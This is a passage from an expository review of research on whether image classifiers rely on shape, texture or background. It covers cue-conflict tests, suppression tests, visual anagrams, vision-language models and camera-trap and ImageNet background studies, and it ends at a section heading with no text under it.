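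Geirhos and colleagues trained the shape-preferring network from one already trained on ImageNet, rather than from random weights, because that gave better results. Some of its shape features may therefore have been there beforehand. Its new preference also came with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, where its top-1 accuracy was 60.2%, against 76.1% for the standard version. The preference for texture isn't unique to networks trained on ImageNet, since a deeper network trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection, had a similar one.

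### Crops, colours and noise

Hermann and colleagues asked which part of ordinary ImageNet training produces the preference for texture. They first tested whether convolutional networks find shape harder to learn, using Navon figures, which are large letters made up of small copies of another letter, so that shape and texture differ only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to learn the large letter.

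Hermann and colleagues then looked at data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly altering training images to add variety. The standard procedure cuts out a rectangle covering anywhere from 8% to 100% of each image and enlarges it to full size. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur but no recognisable outline, and it is still labelled "cat". When they took crops from the centre instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet. It also rose in the other two networks they tried. All four became less accurate on ImageNet, ResNet-50 by about six points.

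Changes to the images' appearance also reduced the preference for texture. Distorting the colours of half the training images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 25.8%, blurring raised it to 25.2%, and adding random noise raised it to 30.7%. Rotating the images by quarter turns had no effect. When Hermann and colleagues combined the useful changes, their effects added up. In the next table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

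| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Top-1, ImageNet | Top-1, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Add colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Add blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Add noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops cover at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alter 75% of the images instead of 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
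| Train three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

None of these changes involves paintings, and the last network still classifies mostly by shape. The first step, however, accounts for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches. Raising the shape bias from 36.1% to 62.2% added less than one point on sketches and lowered accuracy on ImageNet by nearly five.

The network's design mattered less. Hermann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that used attention, the mechanism transformers use to mix information between positions, instead of convolution. Its shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the matching convolutional network. A network designed to imitate the primate visual system, and the best of its family at predicting brain recordings, scored 20.3%. Among 16 high-performing networks trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias, the opposite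 of the trade-off in the table.

They also compared training objectives. SimCLR, which needs no labels, trains a network to give two altered versions of the same image similar representations. It produced a shape bias of 37.0%, against 21.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on labels in the usual way. But SimCLR relies on heavy cropping, colour distortion and blur, and a network trained on labels with the same alterations scored 40.4%, so the alterations seem to explain the gain in this comparison.

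Another training objective shows why the shape-bias formula can mislead. A ResNet-50 trained to tell how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, more than ten points above the standard network, but it named the right shape on 14.2% of the images, hardly more than the standard network's 13.5%. Its score was higher mainly because it gave fewer texture answers, 29.8% compared with 48.2%. For the network in the last row of the table, however, shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3%.

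### Shape information in networks that answer by texture

Geirhos and colleagues wrote that ResNet-50 learns a "texture-based representation" on ImageNet. But their experiment recorded only classifications, so it cannot show whether the representation lacks the cat's shape or contains it but gives the elephant texture more weight.

Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of ImageNet networks to identify either the shape or the texture of the cue-conflict images. Using the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the probe identified the shape of 66.2% of held-out images and the texture of 80.9%. Guessing would have given 6.25%. The network's own output matched the shape on only 15.7% of the images. In AlexNet, the probe identified shape more often than texture, at 77.9% against 65.6%.

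These scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best its probe reached at any point in training. A probe might also have identified the shape category from small fragments of the original object that survived style transfer, rather than from the whole outline. However, a BagNet with 17-pixel patches, trained directly on the same images, learned the shapes less well than the textures, so identifying the shape seems to require more than small fragments.

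Together, the two papers show that the network has information about shape even though it prefers texture. In the notation used earlier for the beach photograph, the strength *a* of the shape feature is well above zero in many of the images that ResNet-50 labels by texture. The cue-conflict test measures how much each cue affects the whole network's answer, and the Stylized-ImageNet results show that training data can change this balance. The final weights alone don't explain the preference, because some of the shape information disappears, or at least becomes harder to reach, before they apply. Shape was harder to decode after ResNet-50 had averaged over positions than before, and it became progressively harder to decode through the layers of AlexNet's classifier. The probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the shape information on ordinary photographs, where both cues agree.

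An experiment in Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, comes closer to an intervention. They used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and 20 ImageNet classes. The network's normalisation layers rescale each channel's activations to a standard range, then multiply them by one learned constant and add another. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs, kept all its filters fixed, and adjusted only these constants on stylised images. Out of 400 cue-conflict images, the number it classified by shape rose from 63 to 130. Training all the weights with stylised images had produced 144. Adjusting existing channels was therefore nearly as effective as learning new filters, and they conclude that ordinary training produces shape features but gives them little weight. The constants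 are spread throughout the network, so the low weight is not confined to the readout.

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how much of a network's representation encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They gave the network pairs of images with the same object in different textures, and pairs with different objects in the same texture. An activation that encodes shape should take similar values for two images of the same object, so they measured how strongly each of ResNet-50's 2,048 final activations correlated between the images in each kind of pair. They attributed 349 dimensions to shape and 692 to texture after training on ImageNet, compared with 536 to shape and 477 to texture after training on Stylized-ImageNet. Nearly all the change happened in the last two of the network's five stages.

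These counts are useful for comparing networks but not as absolute quantities. The method still assigned 276 shape dimensions to a BagNet with 9-pixel patches, which cannot represent an outline, so much of ResNet-50's 349 may be an artefact. Islam and colleagues also found that a network can classify an image by shape without encoding the whole shape. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet correctly classified one stylised picture of a bird, but a small decoder attached to its activations could recover only part of the bird's silhouette.

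### Whether shape makes networks more robust

Geirhos and colleagues also argued that a network that relies on shape should classify damaged images more accurately, because noise, rain and snow easily disrupt an object's texture but leave its shape much the same. Their ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet beat the standard one on nearly all the distortions they tried, including noise and reduced contrast, but not on blur.

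Their results on ImageNet-C, a test set with 15 kinds of artificial damage, fit the argument less well. The standard ResNet-50 had an error score of 76.7, where lower is better. The network trained only on stylised images, with its shape bias of 81%, scored 77.3. Only the network trained on both ordinary and stylised images did clearly better, at 69.3. The purely stylised network was at a disadvantage because it was also worse on undamaged photographs, but the comparison suggests that something other than shape bias caused the improvement.

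Stylised training makes texture useless as a cue and also shows the network a much greater variety of images. Mummadi and colleagues separated these effects by also training networks on edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of the contours in each photograph. Edge maps contain no texture and add no variety of style. The table covers the 100 cue-conflict images whose shape and texture each belonged to one of the 20 classes. The shape bias in the third column is calculated from the two counts before it.

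| Images added to ordinary photographs in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

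Training on edge maps more than quadrupled the number of shape answers and made the network slightly less robust. The most robust network, in the last row, was trained on images that mixed real textures with painted ones, and it gave far fewer shape answers than any other network with added images. Mummadi and colleagues judge shape bias by the number of shape answers, which ranks the network trained on edge maps above the one trained on stylised photographs. Geirhos and colleagues' formula reverses that order because the stylised network gave almost no texture answers. Edge maps raised both measures without making the network more robust to damaged images, so the main result holds either way. Mummadi and colleagues attribute the robustness to variety of style in images that otherwise stay close to natural photographs, and regard the shape preference as a by-product. Styles taken from other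 ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as those taken from paintings.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Networks with a higher shape bias were consistently less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. On damaged images, sketches and adversarial examples, shape bias did not consistently predict performance, and the relationship often depended on the training method. On a collection of unusually difficult natural photographs, only networks with a strong texture bias did much better than the rest, though the most texture-biased network was not the best. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that some earlier correlations arose because researchers had compared networks of different designs.

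*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compares networks trained with different data augmentations. It finds that those with more shape bias are usually more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise, although shape bias was supposed to protect against noise as well.

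## Later tests of whether networks prefer texture

Shape bias may predict robustness poorly because the cue-conflict test does not measure what its name suggests. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reject the original experiment's conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that ordinary convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape (small contours and parts of objects). Other critics of the test have reached different conclusions about the same networks.

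### Problems with the cue-conflict images

Burgert and colleagues object that the images do not isolate texture. Style transfer copies colours and small contours along with the surface pattern. In their example, a boat is repainted with the "texture" of chairs, and a network that answers "chair" may have recognised part of a chair.

They also object that the texture fills the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only one part of it. ResNet-50 averages over all positions before its readout, so a cue present everywhere has an advantage. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues tested 86 models on a version of the images with texture only inside the object's outline. Shape bias rose substantially, by about as much as training on stylised images raises it on the original test.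 This gives the objection some support, although a plain background also makes the outline easier to see.

The third objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes of the categories, which may have drawn their attention to shape. This could have inflated only the human score, since the networks saw no icons. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own experiment, but they also used different images, so they did not measure how much the icons had mattered.

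The human score probably also reflects people's difficulty recognizing the textures, which Hermann and colleagues had noticed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images. They got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. They also agreed with each other more about shapes, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.29 for textures (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In some images the shape disappears instead, as when elephant skin covers the outline of a keyboard.

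Kim and colleagues also criticise the formula. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 8 / 10, or 80%. A network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same score, although the first network names either one in only 10% of images. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) had already recognised this problem in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, co-written by Geirhos, one of the test's inventors. They note that a model could reach a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every image it would otherwise have classified by texture, so they report accuracy alongside shape bias.

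Finally, the test counts only the ImageNet classes in its 16 categories. If a network's top prediction is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test records "cat". For the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues examined, this restriction raised the average share of correct shape answers from 4% to 20%, and of correct texture answers from 21% to 30%. Most of the recorded shape answers were therefore not the networks' top predictions. However, the restriction hardly changes ResNet-50's shape bias, which is 19% with all classes and 22% with the restricted set.

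### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose to measure how much a network depends on a cue, rather than which cue wins a conflict. They weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and calculate

relative accuracy = accuracy with the cue weakened / accuracy on the original images.

The researchers used 50 photographs from each of the original 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into squares and shuffled them, using a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour, smoothing surfaces while keeping strong edges. They removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of names or clicked "not clear".

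| | Squares shuffled, 3 by 3 | Squares shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, plain training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, with a ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

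The plain ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy when a filter smooths the texture, but only 28% when the image is divided into a 6 by 6 grid and the squares are shuffled. A network that relied mainly on texture should show the opposite pattern, since shuffling preserves the texture inside each square.

Training makes a large difference. The second ResNet-50 has the same layers as the first and keeps 62% of its accuracy on the finer grid, about as much as the ViT. Part of this gain may come from training on images somewhat like the shuffled ones, because the modern recipe erases rectangles from training images and pastes in rectangles from other images. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities could affect their results. CLIP comes closest to people overall.

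The 80% figure also comes from favourable images, since most were the photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy was 62% after smoothing and 24% after shuffling. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more than smoothing, as it did in 88% of the classes, but the loss from smoothing was no longer small. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall.

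### Medical and aerial images

The suppression method needs no style transfer or everyday objects, so Burgert and colleagues could apply it to other kinds of image. They trained ResNet-50s from random weights on five medical datasets and five datasets of aerial and satellite photographs. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing moderately reduced performance on tissue and blood cells but had little effect on skin lesions and retinas.

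Smoothing substantially reduced accuracy on all five collections of aerial photographs, while shuffling reduced it less than on everyday photographs. Classes such as farmland and residential areas have a characteristic texture but no fixed outline. The same architecture therefore learned to depend on different cues in different collections, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference for texture built into convolution.

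A network's learned preference for shape or texture can be poorly suited to its next task. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared a standard convolutional network with a version whose filters cover a wider area, which encourages the use of shape. Both networks' filters were kept fixed, and a new readout was trained for each dataset. The wider filters raised accuracy on sketches from 54.5% to 57.6% but lowered it on dog breeds from 71.5% to 45.0%. Many breeds have similar outlines and differ in their coats, so a network trained on ImageNet, which has many dog classes, can reasonably rely on fur.

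### What shuffling and smoothing also change

The comparison between 80% and 28% is unfair because the two alterations removed different amounts of their cues. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by local contrast and fine detail, and shape by how well the edges matched those of the original. The filter left 52% of the texture score, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape score. The filter is designed to keep strong edges, so it also keeps coarse patterns such as a zebra's stripes. Networks did much worse than people on Geirhos and colleagues' silhouettes, which had no texture left.

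Shuffling probably damages texture as well, although the texture score stays at 100%. That score cannot exceed 100% and does not fall when an image gains edges, so it cannot register the new borders between squares. A rough calculation shows how much these borders could matter. On a 6 by 6 grid, each square is about 37 pixels wide. Suppose that a network collects evidence from patches 33 pixels wide, as the largest BagNet does. A patch can avoid crossing a border at only about 5 of every 37 horizontal positions, and the same holds vertically, so

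(5 / 37)² ≈ 0.018,

and fewer than 2% of the patches survive intact. For patches 17 pixels wide, the share is about 32%. Shuffling would therefore badly disrupt a network that looked only at small patches and never used an object's overall shape.

To check for border effects, Burgert and colleagues copied the two-pixel-wide borders of a shuffled image onto the unshuffled original. With an 8 by 8 grid, these lines alone reduced the plain ResNet-50's score to 54%, and the full shuffle reduced it to 7%. With a 4 by 4 grid, the scores were 81% and 55%. The lines therefore explain only part of the drop. This control doesn't reproduce the other effect of shuffling, which is that a patch straddling a border contains parts of two unrelated regions.

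An older result suggests that this effect is large. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs without leaving seams, VGG-16 lost only about eleven points of accuracy. The comparison is loose because VGG-16 is a different network and they scored it differently. Testing the same ResNet-50 on a seamless scramble of the same photographs would give a better answer.

Suppressing a cue avoids the defects of style transfer, but a network may then fail on an altered image only because the image is unlike those it was trained on. Geirhos and colleagues used cue conflicts because of this problem.

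### Two definitions of texture

Part of the dispute is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues define texture by its uniform statistics and say it can contain small shapes, such as the bottles in a wall of bottles.

Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail, and they count the contours of parts, as well as the whole outline, as shape. Under their definition, the contour of a single bottle in a wall of bottles is local shape, so a network that recognises the wall from the individual bottles is using local shape. The older definition would count this as using texture.

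The two groups largely agree about the plain ResNet-50 once their definitions are clear. It gets much of its evidence from small regions and less from their arrangement. In the suppression test, it keeps 83% of its accuracy when the image is divided into a 3 by 3 grid and the squares are shuffled, which fits the success of BagNets. Neither experiment supports the older idea that such a network recognises an object mainly by its complete outline.

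The definitions resolve only part of the disagreement. If "texture bias" suggests that a network needs the finest details of fur or skin, the smoothing results are evidence against it. Preferring a cue also differs from depending on it. Suppose that in a photograph of a cat, the shape adds 2 points to the score for "cat", the texture adds 3, and the network needs 1.5 points to choose "cat" over every other class. Without the texture, the score is 2, so the network still answers "cat". If the texture is replaced with an elephant's, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network answers "elephant". A network can therefore follow texture in most conflicts and still classify images well without it.

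By the same arithmetic, this network should also manage without shape, because 3 is more than 1.5, but the real ResNet-50 fell to 28%. Either texture contributes less in ordinary photographs than the cue-conflict test implies, or shuffling damaged the texture too. The calculation about patches makes the second explanation plausible, but no experiment described here distinguishes between them. The title of Burgert and colleagues' paper therefore claims more than their experiment can show. They do show that the texture preference seen in cue conflicts is not a good measure of how much a network needs fine surface detail.

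In a 2024 study, Gavrikov, Geirhos and colleagues still used the original images and described ImageNet-trained convolutional networks as biased towards texture, though they accepted that shape information can be present in the layers before the readout. The study predates the suppression tests, so it is not a reply to them.

### Outlines and surfaces in separate images

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which shows a network one cue at a time. It has ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. The shape images are white contours on black. For the texture images, a program cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them in a way meant to avoid a visible grid. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

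The score uses the network's whole ranking of the 1,000 classes. If the correct class has rank *r_i* for image *i*, and there are *N* images, then

sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ_i 1/*r_i*.

A network scores 1 if the correct class is its first guess, 0.5 if it is the second, and 0.01 if it is the hundredth. Shape and texture get separate scores, so a network can be good at both. The last column of the table gives shape bias on the old cue-conflict images for comparison.

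| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias, old test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6% |
| ResNet-50, plain training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary and stylised images | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

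The last two rows show that the old ratio can be a poor guide to how well a network recognises each cue. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, produces by far the highest shape bias in the table, but the resulting network recognises outlines less well than the plain ResNet-50. Modern training improves recognition of both cues but leaves the ratio almost unchanged.

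The plain ResNet-50 recognises outlines and surfaces about equally well, which doesn't fit a strong preference for either texture or shape. But that balance depends on the choice of categories. When Kim and colleagues repeated their comparison of training methods with less distinctive categories, the methods meant to promote shape no longer had a statistically significant effect. White contours on black also look unlike photographs, which may lower the shape scores. And because each image contains only one cue, the test measures how well a network can recognise each cue, not which one it follows when both are present.

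They also found that the suppression test often showed no shift towards shape after training meant to produce one, and they treat this as a weakness of the test. That conclusion assumes the training worked as intended, which is part of what a test of shape and texture should establish.

### The same pieces in a different order

A contour drawing still contains many small clues, such as the curve of an ear. To isolate the arrangement of the parts, Doshi and colleagues used visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

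They made the pictures with a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step, the model estimated the noise twice, once for each order of the pieces. The program then put the second estimate back into the first order and combined the two, so that the same pieces could gradually be arranged to show either animal.

The test has 72 pairs of pictures, covering nine animals. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly, so guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81. No single piece is enough to identify the animal, because both pictures in a pair are made of the same pieces.

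The plain ResNet-50 solved 16.7% of the pairs. A ViT trained on ImageNet labels solved 23.6%. SigLIP, a ViT of the same size trained on images and captions, solved 77.8%, although the two ViTs have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (76.4% and 75.0%). One version of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, solved 61.1%. The best models approached the human score. The BagNets solved between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the small patterns where two pieces meet are not enough to solve the task.

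Stylised and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across all 86 models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so either one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The anagram score also correlated more strongly with robustness to noise (0.81) than shape bias did (0.62). Much of the earlier confusion about shape and robustness may have arisen because shape bias rises whenever a network gets worse at texture.

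Some of SigLIP's lead over models trained on ImageNet may reflect familiarity with the anagrams' style. The anagrams look like paintings, which are probably more common among the captioned web pictures used to train SigLIP than among ImageNet's photographs.

The experiments inside the networks are less open to this objection. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in individual layers of DINOv2. When each patch could receive information only from patches one or two steps away, the network's CLS token changed and its anagram score fell sharply, especially when the restricted layer was in the middle of the network. Allowing information only from patches farther away had little effect. The ViT trained on labels depended much less on long-range connections.

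They also compared the representations of pairs of pictures, layer by layer. Some pairs shared their pieces but showed different animals, some showed the same animal in different pieces, and some had neither in common. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another model trained with captions, shared pieces made two representations more similar. Just past the middle, a shared animal began to make them more similar too, and by the final layers shared pieces no longer had any effect. In ResNet-50, shared pieces had the larger effect in every layer, and even in the last layer a shared animal made only a slight difference.

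ResNet-50's final representation thus seems to encode the arrangement of parts only weakly. This measure of similarity depends mostly on the strongest features, so it can miss weak ones that a probe would find. The result is therefore compatible with Hermann and colleagues' success in decoding shape from the same kind of network. Their probe could also use local contours, which don't help with anagrams.

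### Larger models and models with language

Adding layers alone raises shape bias only slightly. On the old test, Kim and colleagues measured 24% for ResNet-18 and 29% for ResNet-152, which has over eight times as many layers. Earlier work reviewed by Gavrikov and colleagues found that ViTs have a higher shape bias than convolutional networks, and that it grows with the amount of training data. Training with captions raises it further in ViTs but not in convolutional networks. A large CLIP model scores about 60%. The only models known to have reached the human level were classifiers built from image generators.

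A vision-language model combines an image encoder, often CLIP's, with a language model that answers in text. Gavrikov and colleagues tested a wide range of these models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4V and an early version of Gemini. In one task, the model chose from a lettered list of the 16 categories. In the other, it wrote a short description, which a program matched to a category. Shape bias averaged 61.6% for the list and 63.9% for the descriptions. Most models classified images by shape more often than by texture, but all had a shape bias well below that of humans.

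The language model seems to contribute less to shape bias than the encoder. For 11 of the models, Gavrikov and colleagues also measured the shape bias of the encoder on its own. The complete model scored higher than its encoder in five cases and lower in six, and only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. A bigger language model did not consistently increase shape bias. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the difference from the encoder was −0.2 points with 7 billion weights, −2.7 with 13 billion and −3.9 with 34 billion.

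A text prompt can still change how much a model relies on shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced their neutral question with instructions such as "Identify the primary shape in the image". They also had another language model repeatedly rewrite the prompt, using the resulting shape bias and accuracy as feedback. Prompts lowered shape bias to as little as 49% and raised it to as much as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. It was often easier to push a model towards texture than towards shape.

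Since the prompt changes neither the image nor the weights, the encoder must be passing on usable information about both shape and texture for at least some images. Gavrikov and colleagues reach the same conclusion by analysing the encoders, and find that the language model tends to suppress one of the two cues in its answer. Prompting only partly controls which cue it suppresses. Even at a shape bias of 72%, the model names the texture in more than a quarter of the images where it recognises either cue.

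## Objects placed on unusual backgrounds

A classifier can use an object's surroundings as well as its shape and texture. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. For cows in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", which are all accurate but omit the cow. For another seaside picture of cows, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". These pictures are only an illustration, and the paper's experiment was on wild animals.

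### The same animals at new camera sites

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when it senses heat or movement. All the pictures from one site have nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the framing. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal such as coyotes and bobcats. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on images from ten of the sites. They then tested it on images taken at those sites on other days and on images from nine new sites.

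| Input | Error at the training sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error more than doubled at the new sites, although they were in the same region and had a similar overall mix of species. But each site had its own mix, so a network could lower its training loss by recognising the site and favouring the animals common there. This shortcut would fail at other sites. The explanation is plausible, but Beery and colleagues did not test it directly.

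Cropping the images removes most of the background and roughly halves the errors, but errors are still more than twice as common at new sites as at old ones. The crops still contain some vegetation, and the sites also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. In one case, the network misclassified a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an unfamiliar site as a whole, not just its background.

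Quadrupling the number of training images from each site raised accuracy on cropped animals at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Beery and colleagues estimate that a class needs about 10,000 training examples to have the same error rate at new sites as it has with 500 at familiar sites, though the trend lines behind this estimate fit the data loosely.

Detection generalized to new sites better than classification did. The score of a network trained to draw boxes around animals fell only from about 77% to 71%. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) describes a procedure based on this idea, in which a general detector finds the animal and a classifier trained on a small set of local images then identifies it.

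### Cutting ImageNet pictures apart

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut up ImageNet photographs and recombined the parts to isolate the background from everything else that changes with location. They grouped some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) to make a dataset called ImageNet-9. They used the program GrabCut to cut out each object along its outline. For pictures of the background alone, they removed the whole rectangle around the object and covered the hole with strips of the remaining picture. They did not use a neural network to fill the hole because it might have learned to associate backgrounds with objects and, for example, added an insect to a flower.

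Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 40% to 50% of the original photographs correctly, while guessing would give 11%. A little of this accuracy came from the size of the removed rectangle, which the tiling did not fully hide. A network trained only on objects against black still scored 23% on the background pictures.

This result shows that backgrounds are informative, but a network trained on whole photographs might still ignore them. Xiao and colleagues therefore pasted each object onto the background of another image, taken either from the same class or from a random one, and defined

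background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds.

The table gives results for two ResNet-50s, one trained on all ImageNet images in the nine broad classes and the other on the full 1,000-class ImageNet.

| Test images | Trained on nine classes | Trained on full ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Background from the same class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
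| Background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background alone | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The network trained on nine classes is 89.9% accurate on same-class backgrounds and 75.6% accurate on random ones, a background gap of 14.3 points. Its accuracy is 20.7 points lower on random backgrounds than on the original photographs, but 6.4 of those points are already lost when the new background belongs to the right class, probably because of the cutting and pasting. The network trained on full ImageNet has a gap of only 6.0 points, less than the 13.9 it loses on same-class backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why it depends less on the background. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by just 2.3 points, and training on more images made no noticeable difference.

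Tests with random backgrounds measure the average effect. To find the worst case, Xiao and colleagues searched for the background most likely to make the network misclassify each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. One background from the insect class made it classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects. These figures measure how vulnerable the network is when someone can choose among many backgrounds, and are a poor guide to how often it fails on ordinary photographs. In unaltered images, the background misled a network trained on ImageNet-9 only about 3% of the time.

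The background helped much more often. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the same network needed it for about 35% of the test images, meaning that it classified the original image correctly but failed when the object was pasted onto a random background. The pasting itself must have caused some of these failures, because the network's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 73.8% even when the new background came from an image of the same class.

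In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet photographs and found that more accurate networks were better at using backgrounds and also less easily misled by them. When a white patch covered the object, ResNet-18 still named the right class out of 1,000 in 0.9% of images, while a much larger network trained on roughly a billion pictures did so in 5.9%. But the more accurate networks also lost less accuracy when a plain or textured background replaced the real one. High accuracy on backgrounds alone therefore does not prove that a network depends on them when the object is visible.

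### Nearer and farther backgrounds

Backgrounds vary in how well they suit an object, but ImageNet-9 distinguishes only between backgrounds from the object's own class and backgrounds from another. In the preprint *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measure the mismatch on a scale. Their dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, has 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes and 1,137 backgrounds. To make each background, they removed the object from an image, filled the hole with an inpainting network and checked the result by eye.

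They took the distance between object and background from the readouts of trained classifiers. Each class's list of weights, *w_c*, defines a direction in the space of representations, and classes that look alike tend to have similar directions. The distance between classes *i* and *j* is

*D_ij* = 1 − (*w_i · w_j*) / (|*w_i*| |*w_j*|),

which is 0 if the two directions are identical and 1 if they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues calculated these distances for ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. Each background counts as belonging to the class of the object that used to be in it, so a yard that once contained a hen is close to other birds.

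Bersch and colleagues pasted objects from all 918 classes onto 260 of the backgrounds, which gave 953,862 pictures, and tested 35 models on them. Every model, including CLIP, became less accurate as the distance between the object's class and the background grew. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower for the farthest 25 classes than for the nearest 25, with an average drop of 14.5 points. Some of this drop could have occurred because the distant pairings happened to contain more difficult cut-outs. After Bersch and colleagues adjusted for the size and position of the object and for the general difficulty of each cut-out and background, the average drop was 9.9 points.

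Accuracy fell with distance on average, but on 76 of the 260 backgrounds it tended to rise. Natural scenes such as forests and fields mostly followed the general trend, while the exceptions were more common among roads, rooms and other human surroundings. Bersch and colleagues suggest that people might expect a wider range of objects in a living room than in a forest, and that networks might have learned the same, but they have not tested this.

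They also tested the models on backgrounds with no object. Six representative models predicted the missing object's class in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This is well above what Sehwag and colleagues found, perhaps because a filled-in background looks more natural than one with a white patch, though the networks and pictures also differed. Across all 35 models, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the missing object's, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Some of the other wrong answers, such as "seashore" for a coastal scene, correctly described what was left in the picture.

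### A distance measure taken from classifiers

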